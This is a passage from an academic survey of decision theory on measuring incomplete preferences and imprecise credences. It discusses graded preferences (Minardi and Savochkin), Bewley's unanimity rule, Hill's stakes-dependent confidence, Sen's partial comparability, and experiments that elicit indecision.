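With a ticket at 0.5, we could call the enriched proposition "almost more probable" than no rain. But the 0.92 measures how far the permissible states agree, not anyone's credence, just as Australia's share over South America measures how far the permissible rankings agree. If preference corresponds to credence, as Rabinowicz proposes, then a degree of commensurability corresponds to a share of belief states, not to a degree of belief.

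Spreading weight evenly raises the same difficulty for value comparisons and credences, because the result depends on how we describe the quantity. Keynes discusses a substance whose specific volume, the space taken up by a unit of mass, lies between 1 and 3. If we spread probability evenly over specific volume, it has a 1/2 chance of being below 2. Density is the reciprocal of specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. If we spread probability evenly over density instead, the chance that specific volume is below 2 becomes 3/4. Similarly, describing the weight on wildlife as an exchange rate changed Australia's share.

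For Hájek and Rabinowicz, the weights on rankings are not credences. If they were credences about which ranking was correct, saying that one trip was almost better than another would just mean that it was very probably better, and incommensurability would be uncertainty about the correct ranking.

The weights obey the rules of probability, but so do shares of a cake, so this does not show that the weights resemble credences in any deeper way. Credences are also connected to action and truth, and these connections help to explain what the numbers mean. As Konek reports, de Finetti and Savage treated being more confident in one proposition than another as, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on the first. Dorr and colleagues think that few philosophers would now define credence exactly in terms of betting dispositions, but bets can still give evidence of how confident someone is. Other philosophers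 appeal to accuracy. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was closer to the truth than a credence of 0.6.

Neither test has an obvious counterpart for the weights on rankings. We cannot settle a bet on a permissible ranking, because nothing that happens later will show that it is the correct one. For the same reason, a weight of 0.9 cannot be closer to the truth than a weight of 0.6. Hájek and Rabinowicz offer an analogy with voting, in which a candidate's support is the sum of the weights of the people who vote for her. The analogy makes it natural to add the weights, but a constitution determines how much each vote counts, and nothing similar determines the weights on rankings.

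A theory of imprecise belief can use something weaker than numerical weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin (1982) that adds a measure of reliability to the functions in a credal set. They illustrate it with three tennis matches. If we know that the players are well matched, the most reliable functions give each a chance of about 0.5 of winning. If we know nothing about the players, reliability is spread over functions that give many different chances. If we know that one player is much better but not which, the most reliable functions are at the two extremes. Before deciding, we discard the functions below some threshold of reliability.

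This proposal needs only an order of reliability, because we never have to add the reliability of one function to that of another. We could likewise rank preference orderings by how reasonable they are, and discard the least reasonable. But we could not derive Australia's share of 0.99 from an order alone, or work out how much agreement can disappear over a series of steps. Hájek and Rabinowicz need weights that can be added to get those results, and so far they have defended such weights mainly by how well they fit our judgements of value.

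## Preferences with a number attached: Minardi and Savochkin's graded preferences

Rabinowicz applied a structure from the theory of value to the theory of probability. Economists have connected the two theories more directly by letting a person's imprecise credences determine how firmly that person prefers one option to another.

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Truman Bewley (1986) formalized Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where we know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where we do not. He kept the standard theory of choice under uncertainty but dropped completeness. The options are acts, which assign an outcome to every state the world might be in. For example, a bet that pays 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise is an act. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On Bewley's unanimity rule, a person prefers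 act f to act g if and only if f has a higher expected utility on every probability function in their credal set.

Suppose that a person's credences in rain run from 0.3 to 0.7, and that utility is the same as money. The bet has an expected utility of p on any function that gives rain a probability of p. The person therefore prefers the bet to any sure amount below 0.3, and any sure amount above 0.7 to the bet. In between, the rule gives no preference. Bewley adds an inertia assumption, on which people give up the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Someone with these credences who has a sure 0.4 will not swap it for the bet, and someone with the same credences who has the bet will not swap it for a sure 0.4.

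The unanimity rule treats all the amounts in the middle alike. But the bet is better than a sure 0.31 on nearly every function in the set, and better than a sure 0.5 on only half of them.

### A grade for each ordered pair

Minardi and Savochkin (2015), in *Preferences with grades of indecisiveness*, refine Bewley's model to record this difference. They keep the credal set, which they call M, and add a measure π of its subsets. The grade of f over g is the measure of the set of functions on which f does at least as well as g:

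μ(f, g) = π({p in M : the expected utility of f on p is at least that of g})

If π is spread evenly over credences in rain from 0.3 to 0.7, the grade of the bet over a sure amount c in that range is (0.7 − c)/0.4.

| Sure amount c | Grade of the bet over c | Grade of c over the bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

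The formula is the same as Hájek and Rabinowicz's, except that it uses the share of credence functions instead of the share of permissible rankings. But all these functions belong to one person's state of mind, so the grade concerns what that person prefers rather than what anyone ought to prefer.

We can recover Bewley's preferences from the grades. A person strictly prefers f to g when μ(f, g) = 1 and μ(g, f) = 0, and is indifferent when both grades are 1. When the alternative is a sure 0.3, the person counts as preferring the bet even though the two options tie on the lowest credence in the set. Bewley's original rule requires the bet to be strictly better on every probability function, but Minardi and Savochkin use a weaker version that allows ties on some functions. Rabinowicz's definition of "better" is stricter than theirs, since one option is not better than another if they tie in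 even one permissible ranking.

The grades also distinguish indecision from indifference. Someone whose only credence in rain is 0.5 is indifferent between the bet and a sure 0.5, so both grades are 1. If the sure amount rises to 0.51, the bet's grade drops to 0. For the person with credences from 0.3 to 0.7, the same increase lowers the bet's grade only from 0.5 to 0.475.

### The axioms

The 2015 article starts from a ranking of ordered pairs, but in the earlier working paper (Minardi and Savochkin 2013), the person reports the number directly. This version is easier to state, and its axioms amount to the following conditions on μ, for any acts f, g and h.

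- **Reflexivity:** μ(f, f) = 1.
- **Reciprocity:** if μ(f, g) < 1, then μ(g, f) = 1 − μ(f, g). Whatever support f lacks goes to g.
- **Weak Transitivity:** whenever μ(f, g) = 1, μ(g, h) ≤ μ(f, h) and μ(h, g) ≥ μ(h, f). An act that is certainly at least as good as g does at least as well as g against everything else.
- **Monotonicity:** if μ(f(ω), g(ω)) = 1 for every state ω, then μ(f, g) = 1. An act with outcomes at least as good in every state is certainly at least as good.
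- **C-Completeness:** if x and y are sure outcomes, μ(x, y) is 0 or 1. The person hesitates only when the outcome is uncertain.
- **Independence:** μ(f, g) = μ(αf + (1 − α)h, αg + (1 − α)h) for any α above 0 and up to 1. Mixing both acts with a third in the same proportion leaves the grade unchanged.
- **Continuity:** as one act gradually turns into another, its grade over any third act changes without jumps, except where both grades are 1.
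- **Nondegeneracy:** for some f and g, μ(f, g) = 1 and μ(g, f) = 0.

The proof that these axioms lead to the formula starts from the pairs with a grade of 1.

1. The axioms make "certainly at least as good" a relation of Bewley's kind. This fixes the credal set, and fixes the utility function up to its zero and unit.
2. By Independence, the grade stays the same if we multiply the differences in utility between two acts by any positive number.
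3. Suppose that f′ does at least as well as g′ on every function on which f does at least as well as g. Weak Transitivity and Continuity then imply that μ(f′, g′) is at least as high as μ(f, g).
4. So the grade depends only on which functions favour an act, and it never falls when more of them do. We can therefore take the grade as the measure of that set of functions.

Under C-Completeness, the model allows no hesitation between the two trips if the traveller knows exactly what each will be like, because the trips are then sure outcomes. It allows hesitation only if the traveller is unsure about something like the weather. To represent hesitation between known trips, we would need several utility functions instead of several credences. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how a unanimity rule for utility functions works.

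### Whether the measure adds up

Minardi and Savochkin's proof requires a capacity, which assigns 0 to the empty set and 1 to the whole credal set, and never decreases when a set grows. The capacity must also vary smoothly and respond whenever an act does worse on even one function in the credal set. The proof doesn't require the measures of two disjoint sets to add up to the measure of their union.

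If rain and no rain are the only two states, requiring additivity makes no difference. This is because the credence functions that favour an act always form an interval that reaches one end of the range of credences, and given Reciprocity, we can turn the grades of these intervals into an ordinary additive measure.

With three states, additivity makes a difference. Suppose that tomorrow will be wet, snowy or dry, and that the credal set contains every way of dividing credence among the three. Bet A pays 3, 1 or 2 in these states, bet B pays 2, 3 or 1, and bet C pays 1, 2 or 3. These are the scores that Kenya, Peru and Japan had for wildlife, history and food, so an even spread gives a grade of 5/9 to A over B, B over C, and C over A. Stretching the scale so that 5/9 becomes 0.9, 4/9 becomes 0.1, and 0, 1/2 and 1 stay the same gives grades that satisfy every axiom, including Reciprocity, but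 are not additive. A has a grade of 0.9 over B, and B has 0.9 over C, but A has only 0.1 over C, while the p + q − 1 bound on agreement among rankings requires at least 0.8.

Reciprocity is also optional. In *A Note on Preferences With Grades of Indecisiveness Without Reciprocity* (2013), Minardi and Savochkin drop it and obtain the same formula, but the capacity may give two opposite grades any sum. The other axioms then need more careful wording. If μ(f, g) = 1 but μ(g, f) = 0.4, it would be far-fetched to call the person certain that f is at least as good, so Minardi and Savochkin count the person as undecided. Certainty requires μ(f, g) to be 1 and μ(g, f) to be either 0 or 1.

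Minardi and Savochkin think Reciprocity is attractive as a norm but may be too restrictive as a description of people. With the even spread, for example, credences from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.55 both give grades of 0.5 each way between the bet and a sure 0.5. Without Reciprocity, someone with little evidence could assign 0.25 each way, so that the two grades sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

### More and less decisive people

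Grades allow a finer comparison of two people than Bewley's model does. Person 1 is more decisive than person 2 if, whenever person 2 leans towards f over g, person 1 leans the same way at least as strongly:

if μ₂(f, g) ≥ μ₂(g, f), then μ₁(f, g) ≥ μ₂(f, g) ≥ μ₂(g, f) ≥ μ₁(g, f).

This implies that the two people have the same utility function, apart from its zero and unit, and that person 1's credal set lies inside person 2's. Suppose that person 1's credences run from 0.4 to 0.6, person 2's run from 0.3 to 0.7, and each person's measure is spread evenly over them. Against a sure 0.5, both give the bet a grade of 0.5. Against a sure 0.45, person 1 gives it 0.75 and person 2 gives it only 0.625, so person 1 is more decisive.

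A smaller credal set does not by itself make someone more decisive. If person 1's credences ran from 0.3 to 0.5, the bet's grade over a sure 0.45 would be only 0.25. This person leans towards the sure amount instead, so neither person is more decisive than the other. Two people with the same credal set can also have different grades, although Bewley's rule gives them identical preferences. If person 1's measure is concentrated around 0.5, with less weight towards 0.3 and 0.7, the bet's grade over a sure 0.4 might be 0.875 instead of 0.75.

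### Confidence and the stakes

Under Independence, the size of a bet does not affect its grade. Brian Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, thinks it should. He describes an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone has seen fifteen draws from it, nine of them black. A small bet wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. A large bet wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million. Both are worth taking if the probability of black is above 0.4, and a statistical test with a lenient 10% threshold rules out 0.4. It seems reasonable to accept the small bet on this evidence while having no settled preference about the large one.

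This violates independence. If utility is the same as money, the small bet is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of playing the large one, so the person must prefer either both bets or neither to not betting.

Hill replaces the single credal set with a nested family of sets. A narrow set contains the credences the person uses when little is at stake, and wider sets express beliefs held with more confidence. The stakes of a choice determine which set to use, and Bewley's unanimity rule then applies to that set. So a person may prefer one option when the stakes are low and have no preference when they are high.

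Hill gives up the standard Independence axiom. His replacement, Pure Independence, requires only that if the person has a preference both before and after the mixing, the two preferences agree. He weakens transitivity in a similar way. Someone might be willing to add one more copy of the small bet however many they already hold, since each addition risks only $10. Transitivity would then require them to prefer 100,000 copies, which amount to the large bet, to none. In Hill's model, they may have no preference between 100,000 copies and none, but they cannot prefer none.

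We can compare Hill's approach with grades by supposing that the nested sets for rain are all centred on 0.5 and widen to the full range from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Sure amount c | Evenly spread grade of the bet | Widest set on which the bet is at least as good throughout | Width as a share of the full range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
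| 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 |

The widths order the comparisons just as the grades do. They also satisfy Minardi and Savochkin's axioms for grades without Reciprocity. When the sure amount is 0.4, the bet would have a grade of 0.5 and the sure amount a grade of 0, so the two grades add up to only half of the scale. The two theories differ more in where the confidence comes from. Minardi and Savochkin take graded preferences as given, whereas Hill derives confidence from ordinary preferences by looking at how high the stakes can rise before a preference disappears.

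In Hill's model, a person who has no preference but has to decide can also choose in two ways. Suppose the stakes require the full range, and the alternative to the bet is a sure 0.4. A cautious person relies only on sufficiently confident beliefs, so they compare the lowest expected utilities, 0.3 for the bet and 0.4 for the sure amount, and take the sure amount. Someone who goes on hunches uses the narrowest set, which contains only 0.5, and takes the bet.

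The cautious method can lead to circular choices. In Hill's example, a person has a credence of 0.6 in one of two states, and this spreads by 0.1 in each direction for every 1,000 that a choice could lose. The options are a sure 500, a risky option that pays 4,100 or loses 2,000, and a milder one that pays 1,000 or nothing.

- Between the sure 500 and the risky option, the credence runs from 0.4 to 0.8. The risky option is worth as little as 440, so the person takes the 500.
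- Between the risky and the milder option, the range is the same. The milder option is worth as little as 400, so the person takes the risky one.
- Between the milder option and the sure 500, nothing can be lost. The credence is exactly 0.6 and the milder option is worth 600, so the person takes it.

Hill shows that a person can avoid such circles by assigning stakes to each option separately instead of to each pair.

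Hill's earlier article, *Confidence in preferences*, applies the same idea to preferences between known outcomes rather than to beliefs. On this account, people should defer a decision when its importance exceeds their confidence in the relevant preferences. Someone might readily choose between Australia and South America for a fortnight's holiday but put off deciding which to emigrate to.

### Fuzzy preferences and transitivity

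A fuzzy preference relation also assigns each ordered pair of options a number from 0 to 1. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, in which things can belong to a set by degrees, and Minardi and Savochkin cite Kaushik Basu's 1984 work on it. A fuzzy relation need not come from a credal set or anything else that would explain the numbers, so a theorist has to define transitivity for it separately.

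Suppose f has a grade of 0.6 over g, and g has a grade of 0.7 over h. The table shows how low the grade of f over h can be under several of the many candidate conditions.

| Condition | Lowest grade of f over h | Which grades satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak Transitivity | No limit | All of Minardi and Savochkin's |
| At least the sum of the two grades minus 1 | 0.3 | Those with an additive measure |
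| At least 0.5 if both grades are | 0.5 | Not all additive ones, as the three weather bets show |
| At least the smaller grade if both are above 0.5 | 0.6 | Additive ones with only two states |
| At least the larger grade if both are above 0.5 | 0.7 | Those that depend only on the difference between two numerical values, one for each option |

Fuzzy theorists often require the grade of f over h to be at least the smaller of the grades of f over g and g over h, even when these are below 0.5. Additive grades can violate this with only two states. If f beats g only when the credence in rain is above 0.58, and g beats h only when it is below 0.42, both comparisons have a grade of 0.3, but there may be no credence at which f beats h.

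Many fuzzy relations satisfy Reciprocity, which leaves no room for incomparability because any support that one option lacks goes to the other. A grade of 0.5 each way then has to represent every kind of balanced indecision.

### Several credal sets at once

Under Bewley's rule, one act is at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. In 2011, Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper proposed the opposite rule, which requires only one such function. In terms of grades, Bewley's rule requires a grade of 1, whereas almost any grade above 0 satisfies Lehrer and Teper's. Bewley's preferences are transitive but incomplete, while Lehrer and Teper's are complete but not transitive.

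Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a family that includes both. A person with generalised Bewley preferences has a collection of credal sets, which we can think of as several selves with imprecise opinions. The person counts f as at least as good as g if at least one self finds it so on every function in that self's set:

f is at least as good as g if and only if, for some set P in the collection, f has at least as high an expected utility as g on every function in P.

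With two selves, the bet on rain produces three different patterns.

| Credences of the two selves | The bet is at least as good as | At least as good as the bet | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.4 to 0.7 | Sure amounts up to 0.4 | Sure amounts from 0.5 | No preference between 0.4 and 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.7 | Sure amounts up to 0.5 | Sure amounts from 0.5 | The same choices as a precise credence of 0.5 |
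| 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.6 to 0.7 | Sure amounts up to 0.6 | Sure amounts from 0.4 | A sure 0.4 is at least as good as the bet, and the bet as a sure 0.6 |

The last pattern violates a mild consistency condition that Nakamura and Yanagita call constant-bound transitivity. Under this condition, if a sure amount x is at least as good as an act, and the act is at least as good as a sure amount y, then x must be at least as good as y. They prove that the condition holds exactly when every two sets in the collection overlap. Completeness holds exactly when no single dividing line cuts through all the sets. In the first pattern, a credence of 0.45 is such a line, because each self has credences on both sides of it. With only two states, a person who satisfies both completeness and constant-bound transitivity must choose as if they had one precise credence.

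Rabinowicz's model of probability also uses a set of credal sets, but it requires all of them to agree. Nakamura and Yanagita's sets belong to one person, and only one of them needs to support a comparison.

Their family connects grades to yes-or-no preferences. Suppose a person treats f as at least as good as g whenever the grade for f over g reaches 0.75. With an evenly spread measure over credences in rain from 0.3 to 0.7, this is the same as having one self for every range at least 0.3 wide. The person finds the bet at least as good as sure amounts up to 0.4, and sure amounts of 0.6 or more at least as good as the bet. *Confidence models of incomplete preferences* (McClellon, 2016) proposes a similar threshold, in which people behave as if uncertain about their own preferences and express one only if it is sufficiently likely to hold.

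With an additive measure, any threshold above one half guarantees constant-bound transitivity, since two sets that each have more than half of the measure must overlap. Such a threshold can still allow cycles. In the example of the three weather bets, a person with a threshold of 0.55 prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What the number measures

Minardi and Savochkin describe the grade both as an inclination to prefer the first option and as confidence that it is better. The grade could also be how often the person chooses that option. They cite Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's theory of random choice, in which a person's choices vary as if the person had a different utility function each time. If the person's credence varied in the same way, a grade of 0.75 would mean choosing the bet over a sure 0.4 about three times in four.

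By contrast, someone who is 75% confident that the bet is better should choose it every time they are forced to choose. Repeated forced choices could therefore distinguish confidence from frequency, as long as people do not remember and repeat their earlier answers.

The confidence reading also has a problem. If π gave the probability that each credence function was correct, the person could average the functions and reach a credence of exactly 0.5 in rain. The bet would be clearly better than a sure 0.4, and the hesitation would make no sense. Anyone who thinks imprecise credences are rational must therefore interpret π differently, perhaps as a measure of how seriously the person takes each function.

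The grade does not measure strength of preference, although the word "inclination" suggests it does, just as a share of rankings does not measure how much better one trip is than another. A sure 0.31 has a grade of 1 over a sure 0.30, although it is hardly worth more. We could measure strength by asking how much people would pay to swap one option for the other.

The 2015 article relies less on people's ability to report numbers, because it needs only comparisons between pairs. A person might be surer that the bet beats 0.4 than that it beats 0.45. But this order alone does not determine the scale, since grades of 0.75 and 0.625 would give the same order as grades of 0.84 and 0.68. Something else, such as choice frequencies, would have to give the exact numbers a meaning.

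We would get different evidence by letting people keep what they have. Suppose we give some people a sure 0.4 and others the bet, then offer each person the other option in exchange. On Bewley's inertia assumption, both groups will refuse. If people choose at random according to their grades, about three quarters of those with the sure amount will swap, as will about a quarter of those with the bet. Qiu (2019), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, proposes a way to measure indecisiveness that gives people an incentive to answer truthfully.

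We could test Independence by offering people Hill's large bet and, separately, a 1 in 100,000 chance of playing it. Minardi and Savochkin's model assigns both offers the same grade over not betting, while Hill's allows people to accept the small chance but hesitate over the bet itself. Such hesitation alone would not refute graded preferences, because people might demand a higher grade when more is at stake. To tell which explanation is right, we would have to ask people how confident they were in their choices as well as what they chose.

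## Measuring how incomplete a ranking is: Sen's partial comparability and later experiments

Each share or grade described so far applies to one pair of options. For example, Australia has a share of 0.99 over South America with $590 off, and the bet on rain has a grade of 0.75 over a sure 0.4. A number for a whole ranking would let us say that one person is more undecided than another, or that one theory of welfare gives a less complete ranking than another.

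The obvious measure of how complete a ranking is would be the proportion of pairs it orders, but this depends on which options we list. The traveller's ranking of the four trips orders two of the six pairs, or 33%. If the travel agent adds an Australian trip with $200 off, the ranking orders four of ten pairs. The proportion rises to 40%, although the traveller is no surer how Australia compares with South America. We can avoid this problem by measuring the latitude that leaves pairs unordered, instead of counting the pairs.

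### One person's gain and another's loss

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, applies this idea to the welfare of different people. Economists had mostly assumed either that gains and losses are fully comparable between people, as Alfred Marshall did, or that they are not comparable at all, as Lionel Robbins did. Sen observed that many of our judgements require some comparability, but not full comparability. We may be unable to say exactly how one Roman's gain compares with another's loss, yet be sure that Nero gained less from burning Rome than all the other Romans combined lost.

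The model starts with a set of admissible weightings of people's welfare. One state of society is at least as good as another if and only if the weighted sum of gains and losses from moving to it is zero or more on every admissible weighting. If the sum is positive on some weightings and negative on others, the two states are unranked, just as two items are when permissible rankings order them differently.

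With two people, only their relative weight matters. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, illustrate Sen's model with two states, one better for the first person and the other better for the second. Suppose that a change gives the first person 3 units of welfare and costs the second person 2. If the first person's welfare has relative weight w, the net gain is 3w − 2, which is positive when w is above 2/3. Sen's degree of comparability is then

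degree = lowest admissible w ÷ highest admissible w

If w can be anything from 1/2 to 2, the degree is 0.25. The net gain is −0.5 at one end of the range and 4 at the other, so the two states are unranked. If we narrow the range to 0.8–1.25, the degree rises to 0.64. The net gain is now at least 0.4, so the change is an improvement.

| Degree | Admissible relative weights | Gain that outweighs a loss of 2 |
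| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Every positive number | No gain is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 2 | 4 or more |
| 0.64 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 2.5 or more |
| 1 | 1 only | More than 2 |

At a degree of 0, one state is better than another only if someone gains and nobody loses. At a degree of 1, we add up welfare and the ranking is complete. In between, the ranking gains comparisons as the range narrows and keeps those it already had, because a sum that is zero or more across a whole range is also zero or more across any part of it. This gives Sen a continuum between no comparability and full comparability.

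A higher degree guarantees a fuller ranking only if the narrower range lies inside the wider one. Weights from 0.3 to 0.45 have a degree of about 0.67, yet they leave a gain of 5 against a loss of 2 unranked, while it is an improvement under all weights from 0.5 to 2, which have a lower degree. The ranges in the table avoid this problem because the highest weight in each is 1 divided by the lowest. With three or more people, each pair has its own ratio, and a single number for society has to combine these ratios.

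A ranking can also be complete at a degree well below 1. If one person gains at least four times what the other loses in every change under consideration, weights from 0.5 to 2 are enough to rank them all. The degree therefore measures how much the weights can vary, but not how often that variation prevents a ranking.

Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, lets a person's weight vary with the decision, so that someone who feels more strongly about a pair of states counts for more in ranking it. This too produces a nested sequence of rankings. In any such sequence, we can give each pair a number, the degree at which it first gets ranked. With symmetrical weights, a gain of 3 against a loss of 2 gets ranked when the degree reaches 4/9, or about 0.44. A gain of 9 against a loss of 8 isn't ranked until the degree reaches about 0.79. These thresholds order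 pairs by how hard they are to rank and, unlike Hájek and Rabinowicz's shares, don't require a measure over the weights.

*Reconciling interpersonal comparability and the intensity of preference* (Fine 1996) also makes the sum of utilities more decisive by restricting the utilities we may assign to people. But Piggins and Salles found that economists had done little with Sen's model. Sen later used a range of weights to trade off things like health and literacy within a single life. That version has the same structure as the traveller's weights on wildlife and history.

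### Separating beliefs from tastes

Sen's weights describe what a planner or theorist is willing to assume. To measure how incomplete one person's preferences are, we have to find how much that person's choices could vary. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2022) gives three such measures, each the width of a range over which the person has no preference.

**Beliefs.** Suppose a bet pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and a lottery offers the same prizes with a known chance of winning. Someone whose credences in rain run from 0.3 to 0.7 has no preference between them when the lottery's chance is within that range, so the measure of belief incompleteness is 0.4. Karni and Vierø prove that this measure always equals the highest credence minus the lowest if the person's preferences come from unanimity over a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions. The size of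 the prizes and the person's attitude to risk make no difference because the bet and the lottery have the same prizes, so anyone who wants more money will pick whichever has the better chance of winning.

**Tastes.** Suppose the person now compares a lottery with known chances to sure amounts of money, but is unsure how much to dislike risk. They have two candidate utility functions, one equal to the amount of money and the other to its square root. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 on the first function and $25 on the second. The measure of taste incompleteness for this lottery is the difference, $25.

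Finally, the overall measure is found by varying both the credence and the attitude to risk, and comparing the bet on rain with sure amounts. The bet is worth the most, $70, with a credence of 0.7 and no dislike of risk, and the least, $9, with a credence of 0.3 and the square-root function. The overall measure is the difference, $61.

The overall measure is not the sum of the other two, because the effect of a person's uncertain taste depends on which credence we combine it with. The gap in credences accounts for $40 of the overall measure (0.4 × $100). The other $21 is the difference between the bet's expected value at the lowest credence, $30, and the $9 it is worth at that credence to someone who dislikes risk. Attitude to risk has a negligible effect when the difference between the prizes is small enough. If the prizes were $101 and $100, for example, the overall range would be about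 40 cents, almost all of it due to beliefs.

Karni and Vierø compare people by whether one of them hesitates wherever the other does. For beliefs about rain, this means that one person's range of credences contains the other's. This test cannot rank a person with credences from 0.3 to 0.5 against one with credences from 0.45 to 0.75, since each hesitates over some lotteries that the other does not. So "more incomplete than" is itself an incomplete relation. Karni and Vierø complete it with their numbers, which are 0.2 for the first person and 0.3 for the second, so the second person's ranking counts as more incomplete.

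Karni and Vierø also connect the comparison to behaviour in a simple investment problem. A person with more incomplete beliefs and tastes might choose any of a larger set of portfolios, so their choice is harder to predict. Such a person is also slower to change a portfolio when prices change. To measure incompleteness in practice, they propose modified scoring rules, which are payment schemes under which people do best by reporting their ranges truthfully.

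Each of these measures concerns a particular event or lottery, and a person may be very undecided about the weather but quite decided about football. Abul Naga and Papi (2024), in *Measuring indecisiveness*, instead rank the decision-makers. They use axioms to derive a new ordering of people by how decisive they are, along with two numerical measures, and illustrate the approach with data on consumer choices.

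### When people can say that they don't know

Most experiments on choice make people pick an option, so they cannot directly detect a missing preference. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, gave people a way to report one. Their main sample was 639 Americans recruited online. Each compared pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Everyone faced the 50 comparisons twice. In one round, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they did not know how they ranked them. In the other round, they had to pick one of the gambles.

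Paying people for what they choose does not work when they answer "I don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti therefore told participants that an algorithm would estimate their tastes from their answers and use the estimate to choose between two further gambles on their behalf. The algorithm ignored any question a participant could not answer, so participants had a reason to skip it instead of guessing.

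Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they did not know. They gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who ever gave it did so in about 7% of theirs. Participants declared indifference slightly more often, in 4.5% of comparisons. They took longest over the comparisons where they reported not knowing, which suggests that they were not using the answer to save effort.

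The experiment can also separate beliefs from tastes, much as Karni and Vierø do in theory. When asked how likely a verb was, 47% of participants were unsure of their estimate. Of these, 43% reported at least one incomplete preference, compared with 36% of those who were sure. One participant was certain that the chance of a verb was 40% but still could not rank 14 pairs. Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with announced probabilities of one third and one half, and as many people reported incomplete preferences as before. They conclude that people were mainly unsure of their attitude to risk. The version with announced probabilities is better evidence, because a self-reported estimate is a rough guide to how precise someone's beliefs are.

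Nielsen and Rigotti think that the true extent of incompleteness is greater. They found that 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference between the two rounds, which they treat as an indirect sign of incompleteness. But random error could also produce this figure. If people made random errors in just 6% of 50 comparisons, about 95% of them would show at least one reversal. Better evidence is that the comparisons people most often reversed were also the ones that other people most often said they could not make. This is still not conclusive, because people probably also make more errors in difficult comparisons.

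Another approach is to let people put off choosing. In 2022, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people's choices were generally more consistent when they could defer at a small cost than when they had to choose. We should expect this if some forced choices aren't based on a preference. But consistency would also improve somewhat if people skipped the questions they were likely to get wrong, whatever made those questions hard.

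*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that combined forced and free choice, with 50 decisions per person. People could select several options from a menu, and in the free-choice treatment they could also avoid or delay the decision at a small expected cost. Gerasimou tested how well each person's decisions fitted ordinary utility maximisation and two models of incomplete preferences. Utility maximisation best explained the decisions of 33% of people. Incomplete preferences best explained those of another 22%, who behaved as if they had stable preferences with gaps. None of the models fitted the remaining 45% (approximately) well.

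### Indecision, indifference and a taste for chance

Someone who picks both of two options may be indifferent, while someone who avoids choosing between them may be undecided. Karni and Vierø define a person as indifferent between two options if anything the person prefers to one is also preferred to the other. If the person prefers neither option but this condition fails, the options are non-comparable. The $100 discount on the Australian trip tests this condition.

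A taste for randomising is harder to rule out. Suppose exactly one of two bets will win, and a person's credence that each will win runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If the person judges every option by its worst case, each bet is worth 0.4. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 0.5 chance of winning whichever bet wins, so the person prefers the coin. They are using the coin as a hedge, and their preferences may be complete.

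In an experiment by Qiu, people chose between 20 euros in a month and an immediate payment of 11 to 20 euros. They could also randomise, choosing any probability of receiving the later payment instead of the immediate one. The vast majority randomised for at least two of the immediate amounts, and they gave the later payment a lower probability as the immediate one grew.

Qiu explains this with a model in which a person has several selves with different utility functions and dislikes disagreement among them. Suppose one of two selves values an option at 1 and the other values it at 0, while both value a sure payment at 0.4. In one version of the model, the person does best with a 41% chance of the option. Three such choices are enough to calculate how far the selves disagree. But the model gives every lottery a single final value, so it produces a complete ranking. Randomising may therefore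 reveal conflict between selves without showing that any conflict remains once the person has weighed their views.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate incomplete preferences from a preference for randomizing by testing whether people would pay to randomize. Participants compared an uncertain bet with lotteries that had the same prizes, and could choose an even chance of getting either. Someone who prefers to randomize should be willing to pay a little for that option. According to Karni and Vierø's summary, about half of the participants chose it repeatedly but in some cases refused to pay to keep it. Cettolin and Riedl take this as evidence of incomplete preferences, and reject mistakes and distorted probabilities as explanations.

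In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) use an experiment that does not rely on willingness to pay. Participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could mix the two bets in any proportion. For each bet, they also reported the chance of winning that would make a lottery with the same prize equally attractive, either as a single number or as a range. If the lottery's chance fell within the range, they received either the bet or the lottery at random.

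A reported range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets is hard to explain with complete preferences, even if the person reporting it likes to hedge.

1. Take a lottery with a 0.54 chance of winning, which is inside both ranges. The person accepts a coin toss between the left bet and this lottery when they could have had the lottery outright, and does the same with the right bet. If their preferences are complete, each coin toss is at least as good as the lottery.
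2. For someone who likes to hedge, mixing two options that are both at least as good as the lottery gives something at least as good as the lottery.
3. Mixing the two coin tosses equally gives a 0.52 chance of winning. Half of the time the person gets the lottery, with its 0.54 chance, and otherwise gets one of the two bets at random, which has a 0.5 chance because exactly one of them wins.
4. So a 0.52 chance of the prize would have to be at least as good as a 0.54 chance, which is absurd.

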